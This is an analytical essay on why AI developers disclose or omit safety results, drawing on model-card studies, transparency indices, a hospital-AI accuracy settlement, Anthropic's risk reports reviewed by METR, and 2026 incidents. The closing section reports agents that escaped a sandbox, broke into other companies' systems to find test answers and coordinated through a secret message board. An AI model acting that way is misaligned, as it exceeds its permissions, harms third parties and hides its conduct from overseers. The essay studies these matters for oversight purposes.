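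Suppose Larkfield publishes a card for its letter-drafting system that doesn't mention prompt injection. The hospitals can't tell whether Larkfield never ran the test, ran it and failed, or even passed and forgot to write it up. If Larkfield instead falsely wrote that the current version had passed, a customer or regulator could later use the statement against the company. An omission is much harder to use that way, so the expected penalty, p·F, is close to zero.

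Readers may not notice when a model card omits a result, whereas a blank cell on the hospitals' form would have prompted a question. Cards therefore fit the economists' model well, in which sellers with bad results hide among sellers with no results. Suppose 100 vendors' cards omit prompt injection. Seventy vendors never tested for it, and half of their products are vulnerable. The other 30 tested and failed. A buyer who knew these figures would see a 65% chance that a silent vendor's product is vulnerable, so a vendor that knows its product failed gains by staying silent. An untested vendor would look better if it said it hadn't tested, because its product has only a 50% chance of being vulnerable. But a vendor that failed could also write "not tested", and the buyer couldn't check.

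### Hugging Face cards since 2022

Liang and colleagues examined every model that was on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Of the 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each developer had filled in.

| Section | All cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
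| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A keyword search can miss a limitation that appears under another heading, but the gap between training and limitations sections is too large for that to explain much of it. The share of cards with a limitations section was also falling. Among the top 100 models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer may help the developer in a dispute, but readers can't learn from it what goes wrong.

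Environmental impact was the rarest section, but its share was rising. In about 85% of cases, the software that built the model had written the section automatically, so nobody had to decide to disclose the carbon emissions. Testing software could add failed safety tests to the card in the same way, though a developer would have a stronger reason to delete those.

Chae and colleagues found that by January 2026, 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models had a card and 376 had safety-specific content. They identified that content by searching for keywords, so a stock phrase could count. Many developers wrote that a model "may generate harmful content" without saying how they had tested it or what they had seen. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found much the same in 100 Hugging Face cards, whose authors often mentioned limitations and safety evaluation but rarely described them in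 depth. These samples differ too much from the 2022 one to show a trend, but they suggest that for popular models, the usual problem is now a thin safety section rather than a missing one.

### What the big developers publish

The best record for large companies is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of an annual survey. It scored 13 companies on 100 items, awarding a point for each item a company disclosed about its flagship model or its practices. IBM scored 95, AI21 Labs 66 and Amazon 39, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was about 41. A company with terrible safety results could therefore score well by disclosing them.

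| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The safeguards it trained into the model | 8 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Results on how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| How far its training data overlaps with its capability tests | 0 |

Wan and colleagues explain that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. In the vendor's formula, publishing capability results raises the chance of a sale, and publishing risk results raises L, the legal cost of an admission. Companies were much more willing to list risks and safeguards than to publish results, perhaps because a list gives a lawyer less to quote.

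The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't comparable because only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same and the researchers made some of the others stricter. Some reversals were real, though. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Some of the blanks had innocent causes. After the researchers discussed draft scores with each company, scores rose by almost ten points on average, mostly because companies clarified or added information. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points, even though it had already submitted its own report on all 100 items. Ten of the 23 companies the researchers approached took no part and received no score. One said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all focus on selling to businesses.

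*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers products instead of companies. It examines 30 widely used AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks such as filling in forms or updating customer records, as of the end of 2025. For 25 agents, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests. For 23, the researchers found no information about outside testing. Nine developers published capability scores.

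The researchers wrote "none" when they could confirm that something didn't exist and "none found" when they couldn't find any public information. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A gap is a little more suspicious when the company has been asked about it and hasn't filled it, although the email may have reached the wrong person.

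Business products had the most gaps. The researchers found no information for 66% of the safety entries on these agents, compared with 44% for chat products. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, reported that an outside firm had penetration-tested its product but left out the methods and results, so the disclosure is about as useful to a buyer as a bare "yes" on a questionnaire.

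Only four of the 30 agents had a system card for the agent itself. The others relied at best on documents about the underlying model. Larkfield rents its model. It could send the hospitals its supplier's excellent card, but they wouldn't learn whether Larkfield's support staff need a second login step.

Full disclosure doesn't prove that a product is safer. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information for all eight safety items, but it was one of eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. Perplexity's Comet browser was another, and the researchers found no safety results specific to that agent. Popular products attract more people looking for flaws, so counts of reported problems are a poor way to compare products.

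### Testing before and after safeguards

A developer that publishes safety results can still leave out the unflattering ones. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), an article for the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should report two kinds of test. One measures how much a model could help someone with dangerous aims before the developer adds safeguards, which shows how bad things could get if someone steals the model or defeats its safeguards. The other measures how well the safeguards stop the model from helping such a person.

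They illustrated this with four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions that measure potentially dangerous knowledge but are harmless enough for a model to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
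|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

A reader who saw only the first column would think GPT-4o and o1 equally dangerous, while one who saw only the second would think o1 about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though o1's safeguards have far more dangerous knowledge to block. Bowen and colleagues set the danger thresholds at 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and GPT-4o exceeded both. They judged o1 suitable for release through OpenAI's own servers as long as nobody could steal the model. The example demonstrates the method but doesn't establish how dangerous the models were, because the thresholds were arbitrary and a model without safeguards might have done better on the chemistry questions.

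Practice varied at the time of the review. OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models, without defining the term, but had not reported results with safeguards. Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards but not without them. Anthropic has since improved. It was one of the three companies in the 2025 transparency index that published results on how well their safeguards work.

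A developer might object that criminals could use a precise score for dangerous knowledge to choose which model to steal. Bowen and colleagues allow for this by setting a lower minimum for disclosure, where the developer reports only whether the model exceeded a threshold the developer had set in advance. They also want government institutes to test versions of the model without safeguards.

The same idea would work for Larkfield's prompt-injection test. Suppose 40 of 100 hidden instructions succeed with its filter switched off and two succeed with it on. If Larkfield reports only the second figure, the hospitals can't see how much they depend on the filter, and they may not worry enough when an update breaks it.

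### Flaws that outsiders find

Security researchers can find problems that a developer left off its model card or never knew about. Whether they report these problems depends partly on whether the vendor has a way to receive reports. In *"Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features"*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) read the policies of 264 AI vendors and sorted them into three groups.

| Group | Share of vendors | What it means |
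|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 17% | The vendor states which AI flaws it wants to hear about |
| Silent | 44% | The vendor doesn't mention AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 39% | The vendor rejects reports of AI flaws or has no reporting channel |

Many of the vendors labelled "restrictive" are probably less hostile than the label suggests. Of the 264 vendors, 96 had no reporting channel, and these seem to make up most of the 103 in the restrictive group. Piao and colleagues think many AI vendors are young companies that put growth ahead of security processes. Such a vendor may not be hiding anything, but it won't hear about its flaws, so it can in good faith write a model card that mentions none.

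Vendors that did address AI flaws had policies that accepted reports of prompt injection 71% of the time. They accepted reports of jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, only 27% of the time, and reports of hallucinations, where a model makes things up, only 17% of the time. Vendors have sensible reasons to be selective. A company can't pay a reward each time a chatbot gets a fact wrong, and it often can't fix a hallucination the way it would fix a software bug. But a hospital would care a great deal about invented details in a patient's letter, and few vendors invite outsiders to report them.

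### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals an AI tool that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also claimed a "critical" rate of less than 0.001%, which equals 1 per 100,000.

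The severe error rate is hard to interpret without a definition. Pieces said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, as many as 54 summaries could contain a severe error. If it is per statement, and each summary has 20 statements, there could be as many as 1,080 severe errors. The number also depends on which errors Pieces considers severe.

A hospital couldn't realistically have checked the claim either. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error, reviewers would need to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find none. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. The buyer therefore had little reason to trust the claim, even though it looked far more precise than a "yes".

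Texas investigated Pieces under the state's consumer protection law. In a September 2024 press release, the Attorney General said the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending Pieces their patients' data in real time.

Pieces paid no fine. Instead, it agreed to explain what any accuracy figure in its marketing means and how the figure was calculated. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces could have an auditor substantiate the figure instead. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Pieces must also give customers documents covering the kinds of data and models behind the product, its intended uses, its known or reasonably knowable limitations, and the misuses that make errors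 or harm more likely. A model card should contain roughly the same information. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) explains that the duties run through 2029, with periodic monitoring by the state. Pieces says the state can end them early.

The words "reasonably knowable" give Pieces less reason to avoid testing, because it would struggle to defend omitting a limitation that an ordinary test would have revealed.

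Pieces denies any wrongdoing and maintains that its rate was accurate. The settlement doesn't establish the true rate. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that the settlement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates and didn't mention safety, and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the settlement. It also pointed out, fairly, that the industry has no common way to classify these errors by severity. Buyers therefore can't compare two vendors' "severe" rates, which is a good reason to publish the definition beside the number.

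As in the SolarWinds case, the vendor got into trouble over a specific claim. A rival that only called its product "highly accurate" would have been harder to prove wrong. Hospitals can counter this incentive to be vague by refusing to accept an accuracy claim that has no number, definition or method.

### Whether anyone reads the card

One could object that few buyers read model cards, so whether a card lists the model's limitations makes no difference to the developer.

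The best test is an experiment by Liang and colleagues in November 2022. They picked 42 popular models whose cards were missing or no longer than 100 words, and one of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write. The researchers compared weekly downloads over the three weeks before and after, with 92 similar models as a control group.

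Liang and colleagues added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the control group's 2.4%. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while the control group's didn't change significantly. They suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and would have affected the control models too. With so few models, much of the 29% could also have come from a couple of them becoming popular for other reasons.

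Observational evidence is no more encouraging. In 2022, models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, but developers may write cards because their models are popular. Among the top 500 open-weight models in 2026, Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and how much its developer wrote about safety and governance. The developer's identity mattered much more. If users rewarded fuller safety documentation, there would probably be at least a weak relationship.

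So the reply may well be right about people who download free models. None of this evidence separates the effect of a limitations section from that of clearer instructions, which would make any model easier to use. It also doesn't cover hospitals choosing between paid products, where a risk analyst may read the card as part of the job.

A card can also matter even when few buyers read it. The SEC's lawyers studied SolarWinds' Security Statement closely, though its customers probably didn't. A published card gives regulators, journalists and rivals something specific to check, which raises p for any false claim in it. That makes developers more careful about what they write, but it also gives them another reason to leave things out.

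Hugging Face could run a better experiment by writing full cards for several hundred models and including a frank limitations section in a random half of them. At 40 minutes a card, 300 cards would take only about 200 hours. Comparing downloads between the two halves would show how much admitting limitations raised or lowered them.

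## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside review

A model card covers one model, usually when the developer releases it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes periodic risk reports. In them, it judges how dangerous its models are, including some it hasn't released, and how well its safeguards work. The second report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has checked parts of both reports, in some cases against evidence that the public can't see. Its reviews give a rare chance to compare what a developer published with what that developer knew.

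### Pressure at a threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds, levels of danger that call for stricter safety measures. Suppose Hollin, an invented developer, promises to stop training if a model reaches a certain threshold before certain safeguards are ready. Its newest model scores close to the threshold. Stopping would delay Hollin by six months while its rivals carried on. Hollin can avoid this by judging that the model falls just short of the threshold, or that its half-finished safeguards are good enough. Either judgement might be defensible, because test results are noisy and Hollin's policy leaves some room for interpretation. But Hollin's own staff decide, and they can continue training only if they reach one of these judgements.

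Birch, the defence contractor with serious gaps, faced a similar temptation over the government's pass mark. Hollin can also change the threshold, because it wrote it.

Anthropic's 2026 policy revision reduces this pressure by separating what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has defended the change partly by pointing to the incentives the old commitments created. If reaching a threshold no longer obliges a company to stop unilaterally, its staff have less reason to deny reaching it.

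Critics say the revision loosens the commitments, because outsiders can hold the company to a promise to stop, whereas a recommendation to everyone lets each developer wait for the others. Both sides have a point, since the revision makes it easier to admit an unmet requirement but also reduces the consequences of admitting it.

The risk reports could make up some of the difference. Under the policy, they describe Anthropic's findings and its progress on its plans, and they are subject to outside review. Readers also need to know which of the industry recommendations Anthropic doesn't follow. Otherwise it could report that it has carried out all its own plans while falling short of much that it considers necessary for safety.

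Anthropic has also changed some of its thresholds since the February report. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons for the changes, but "not reached" in one report may refer to a different threshold than "not reached" in the other.

### Eleven months without a filter

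Anthropic's August report candidly discloses a lapse that outsiders could hardly have found themselves. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. It admitted that these had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its own February verdict as a result (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The gap had lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it.

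The article's headline shows one drawback of the admission, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz came away trusting the company somewhat more. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he called the report a "moderately positive update", provided that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst mistakes. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all.

He is one close reader of AI safety documents, not a buyer, so his reaction is weak evidence about w0, the chance that a candid vendor wins a contract. But his reasoning would also apply to a buyer. A risk analyst who already assumes that every vendor has a few bad gaps loses little confidence in a vendor after reading about its gaps, and may gain some because the vendor reported them.

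### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's claim about AI-assisted research is easier to follow because METR saw the private version. The worry behind the claim is that AI could help build better AI, which would speed up research further, perhaps to a pace no one can oversee.

METR had already criticised the February report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but that it agreed because of other evidence, including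 its own tests of the model.

The policy now has a threshold for acceleration. Anthropic reaches it if its models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, and further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues. Anthropic would also reach the threshold with a model that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, but it does not think it is close to having such a model.

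In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private account, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

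METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, just under the threshold of two. At that pace, a year's work brings about 11 days less progress than the threshold requires, a difference too small for anyone to measure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was arguably true, and Anthropic had some reason to choose it. But it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold, which was the most useful fact. The wording resembles the generous reading that lets Larkfield answer "yes" about an old prompt-injection test.

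In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, though most of the researchers concerned, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it hadn't. METR therefore objected mainly that the public report understated the acceleration, and didn't accuse Anthropic of hiding a clear breach.

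### What METR found inside

On the same day, METR published the results of a longer investigation into how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models for the analysis.

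Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on a score that combines many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Composite score, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
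| Composite score, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Composite score, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR estimated, with a good deal of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. This much larger effect is compatible with METR's figure, since an engineer who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon still has to wait for the training runs, and all ten may fail.

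METR had stronger evidence than the estimates in the table. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

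Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the team, read the assessment and the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes her conclusion, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation, and backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the unredacted report. A subpoena would be a legal consequence of partial openness, because a developer that had never let METR in would have no redacted report for Congress to demand in full.

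### The securities filing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and described the same issue to investors in three versions of a filing. On 26 October, it warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

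Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because its threshold is to "observe or expect" a doubling. Expectations count because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the system card concerns a single model and the determination concerns the company's direction.

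Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, Anthropic also doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects and when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but couldn't publish them. Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic considers the threshold met but can't check its reasons.

METR's review may have influenced the change, since Anthropic had seen the text before publication to redact it. But new data could also have changed the company's mind, and the sequence of dates doesn't show which explanation is right.

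Meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to take steps as drastic as Hollin's promise would require. Its plans include recording critical development work so that AI can look for threats from staff or models, ambitious security research, and systematic tests of whether its models are pursuing the wrong goals. None of these plans would halt training. Anthropic declared the threshold met when it could have kept calling the evidence uncertain, which fits Karnofsky's argument. The episode equally fits the critics' argument that the declaration commits the company to less.

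### Why a share offering makes omissions expensive

A company that sells shares to the US public has to file a registration statement. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if that statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. Unlike most investors who sue over a company's later accounts, they don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

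Suppose Hollin sells 100 million shares at $50 and leaves an important fact out of its filing. When the fact emerges, the price falls to $40. Investors could claim up to $10 a share, or $1 billion, minus any part of the fall that Hollin can show had another cause. Readers of a risk report seldom have a comparable loss to claim, because they haven't bought anything in reliance on it. F, the penalty for a false answer, is therefore much larger for the filing than for the risk report.

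Directors and the executives who sign the document can also be personally liable unless they investigated properly.

Admitting a problem in the filing can even reduce the legal risk. An investor who read about it before buying will struggle to claim that the company hid it, so L, the legal cost of an admission, may be negative. But the warning has to be accurate, and US courts have sometimes found it misleading to warn that something might happen when it already had. A careful lawyer would therefore have good reason to replace "may not identify" with an admission that the company had missed an acceleration before, though Anthropic hasn't said why it changed the wording.

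Anthropic's willingness to say that its AI is speeding up its research is weaker evidence of candour than an admission about faulty filters. A hospital can believe Larkfield's bare "no" because Larkfield gains nothing from it. But investors may be pleased by Anthropic's statement, which discloses a danger but also suggests that the company is ahead of its competitors.

### Who controls METR's reports

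METR's terms changed during 2026. In October, it reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developer didn't intend, under the old terms. It did its November work under the new ones.

| | October review | November review and assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The private report, internal data and staff interviews |
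| Could Anthropic block publication? | Yes | No |
| What could Anthropic redact? | Any part | Any non-public information |
| What did it redact? | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The older terms come from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

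Anthropic still decides what to redact, but METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR did this in November, with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore discount a conclusion that rests on redacted evidence, even without knowing what that evidence is.

Anthropic redacted nothing when it had the most power to do so but redacted a great deal when it had less power, probably because METR had seen more by then. Evaluators who read only a risk report have few trade secrets to reveal. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, because a developer could keep it at zero by showing evaluators nothing sensitive.

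In SOC 2 audits and federal cloud assessments, the vendor pays the assessor. This arrangement avoids that weakness, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access. Anthropic could decline individual requests during the assessment, although it gave METR more access than METR expected. METR neither asked to try the unreleased models itself nor did so. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful, as does an auditor that wants to keep a client. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in November, which suggests that this pressure did not silence it.

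### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI introduced a different kind of document, the safety case, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. A risk report looks back over several months, while a safety case can inform a decision the company has yet to make, so an admitted gap could stop the company from going ahead.

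That also gives a team writing a safety case a strong reason to leave doubts out, because the team wants approval, much as Larkfield's salesperson wants the contract signed. A safety case doesn't inherently have to include unanswered objections. Some safety engineers therefore require a list of "defeaters", reasons why the argument might fail, with the response to each. OpenAI could require the same and give reviewers the right to add their own. If a reviewer doubts that a test would catch a model that hides its abilities, that doubt would stay in the file after the release.

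Anthropic's August report offers a partial model. Its misalignment section divides the argument into eight main claims, several with a stated confidence level, such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely". It also lists limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. These are real doubts about the central argument. But the acceleration claim shows that a report can discuss such doubts at length and still include an important one only in the private version.

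Better documents may not be enough yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature when companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can clearly prove or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If Cotra is right, a reviewer who signs off on a safety case is mostly endorsing the developer's judgement, and a record of the remaining doubts may be more useful than the verdict.

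### When a warning informs a rival

Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can't tell whether it also removed embarrassing material, but the concern about competitors makes economic sense. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that can't warn of a danger without also hinting that it is ahead. Ding hasn't tested this theoretical model on data.

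When a laboratory has evidence that its model is dangerous, publishing a warning lets defenders protect themselves, for example by patching vulnerable software. The warning proves the danger but doesn't directly reveal how advanced the laboratory's research is. However, dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival learns something about the laboratory's progress before deciding whether to keep to its planned pace or speed up.

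The laboratory's gain from warning is

b − k − K·x

where b is the benefit of the warning to the laboratory, including any reward, k is the cost of preparing it, x is the chance that the rival speeds up, and K is what the laboratory loses if that happens. K is larger for an advanced laboratory, because it has a more valuable lead to lose.

In Ding's numerical example, b is 4, and k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. An advanced laboratory has a K of 3, and any other has a K of 1. Advanced laboratories make up 70% of those with a dangerous finding. The rival gains 10·m − 6 by speeding up after a warning, where m is the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories. It therefore speeds up only if m is at least 0.6.

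If the rival never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often. Then m would be 0.7, and the rival would gain 1 by speeding up. If the rival always sped up, an advanced laboratory would warn only when k was below 1, while others would warn whenever it was below 3. Then m would fall to about 0.44, and the rival would lose by speeding up. The model's equilibrium lies between these two cases, with the rival speeding up after about 61% of warnings. At that rate, advanced laboratories, which have the most valuable leads, publish 18% of their dangerous findings and the others publish 28%, even though both have equally good evidence of danger.

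Subsidizing warnings leads to more of them, but the rival also responds more often. The next table shows the effect of different rewards in the same example. The last column compares the chance of an accident with the chance when nobody can send warnings.

| Outside reward for a warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after one | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
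| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

A modest reward makes everyone safer here, but a large one does harm. A regulator might not notice the race speeding up, because the share of warnings from advanced laboratories stays at 60% across the first three rows.

In the model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if there is no outside reward for giving them. The laboratory would suffer in the accident too, so it warns only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. Publicity can break this guarantee because it works like a subsidy. If a warning attracts customers or investors, a developer might publish it even when it reduces safety. Ding notes that OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's April warning about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing".

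In the example, reporting reduces accident risk more when laboratories can also report privately to a smaller group of defenders, for the same outside reward of 3.25. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so privately. The rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, down from 61%, and both kinds of laboratory report more of what they find. The reduction in accident probability grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. These results assume that private reports never leak to the rival.

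The results depend on the rival believing it can still catch up. If the lead looked too large to close, a warning might discourage the rival instead, and advanced laboratories would have more reason to issue one. Ding also acknowledges that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's April warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

The model applies more to dangerous capabilities than to ordinary gaps. A competitor that learns Larkfield keeps its logs for 90 days has no reason to speed up its own research. But Larkfield's supplier might well hesitate to publish how easily its newest AI model can break into a hospital's network.

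Ding suggests requiring developers to give an outside body confidential records of all their evaluations, so that it can compare those records with the developers' published warnings. METR made a small comparison of this kind between the private figure of 1.97 and the public "not yet". It could do so because Anthropic had invited it in, and other developers don't have to do the same.

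## OpenAI's and Anthropic's incident disclosures in 2026

Anthropic decided when to publish its risk reports and what they would cover. OpenAI had much less choice about disclosing its models' attack on another company in July 2026, because the victim went public first. Over the next three months, both developers described cases of their models acting on other people's systems. State and federal officials responded with demands, subpoenas and a lawsuit. These responses are some evidence of how US authorities treat an AI developer that admits a serious failure.

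### What the companies disclosed, and when

On 16 July, the model-sharing website Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test, apparently without anyone telling them to.

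Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the day before, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

The details of the Hugging Face attack came out slowly. On 24 July, with executives at other AI companies pressing for more, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Five days later, Hugging Face published its own 23-page report, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post (Fortune, 2026). At a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had coordinated through a secret message board. OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked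 Hugging Face*, 2026).

In that report, OpenAI admitted that monitoring software had alerted it to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. The agents had also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company, and into an account on a service that OpenAI did not name, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also said that agents had used an internal tool to message one another in May and had caused an outage in early July.

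OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for an outside analysis, which they published on the same day. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions that METR pointed out. The narrow date range is probably a bigger limitation, because it leaves out the June alert and the activity in May.

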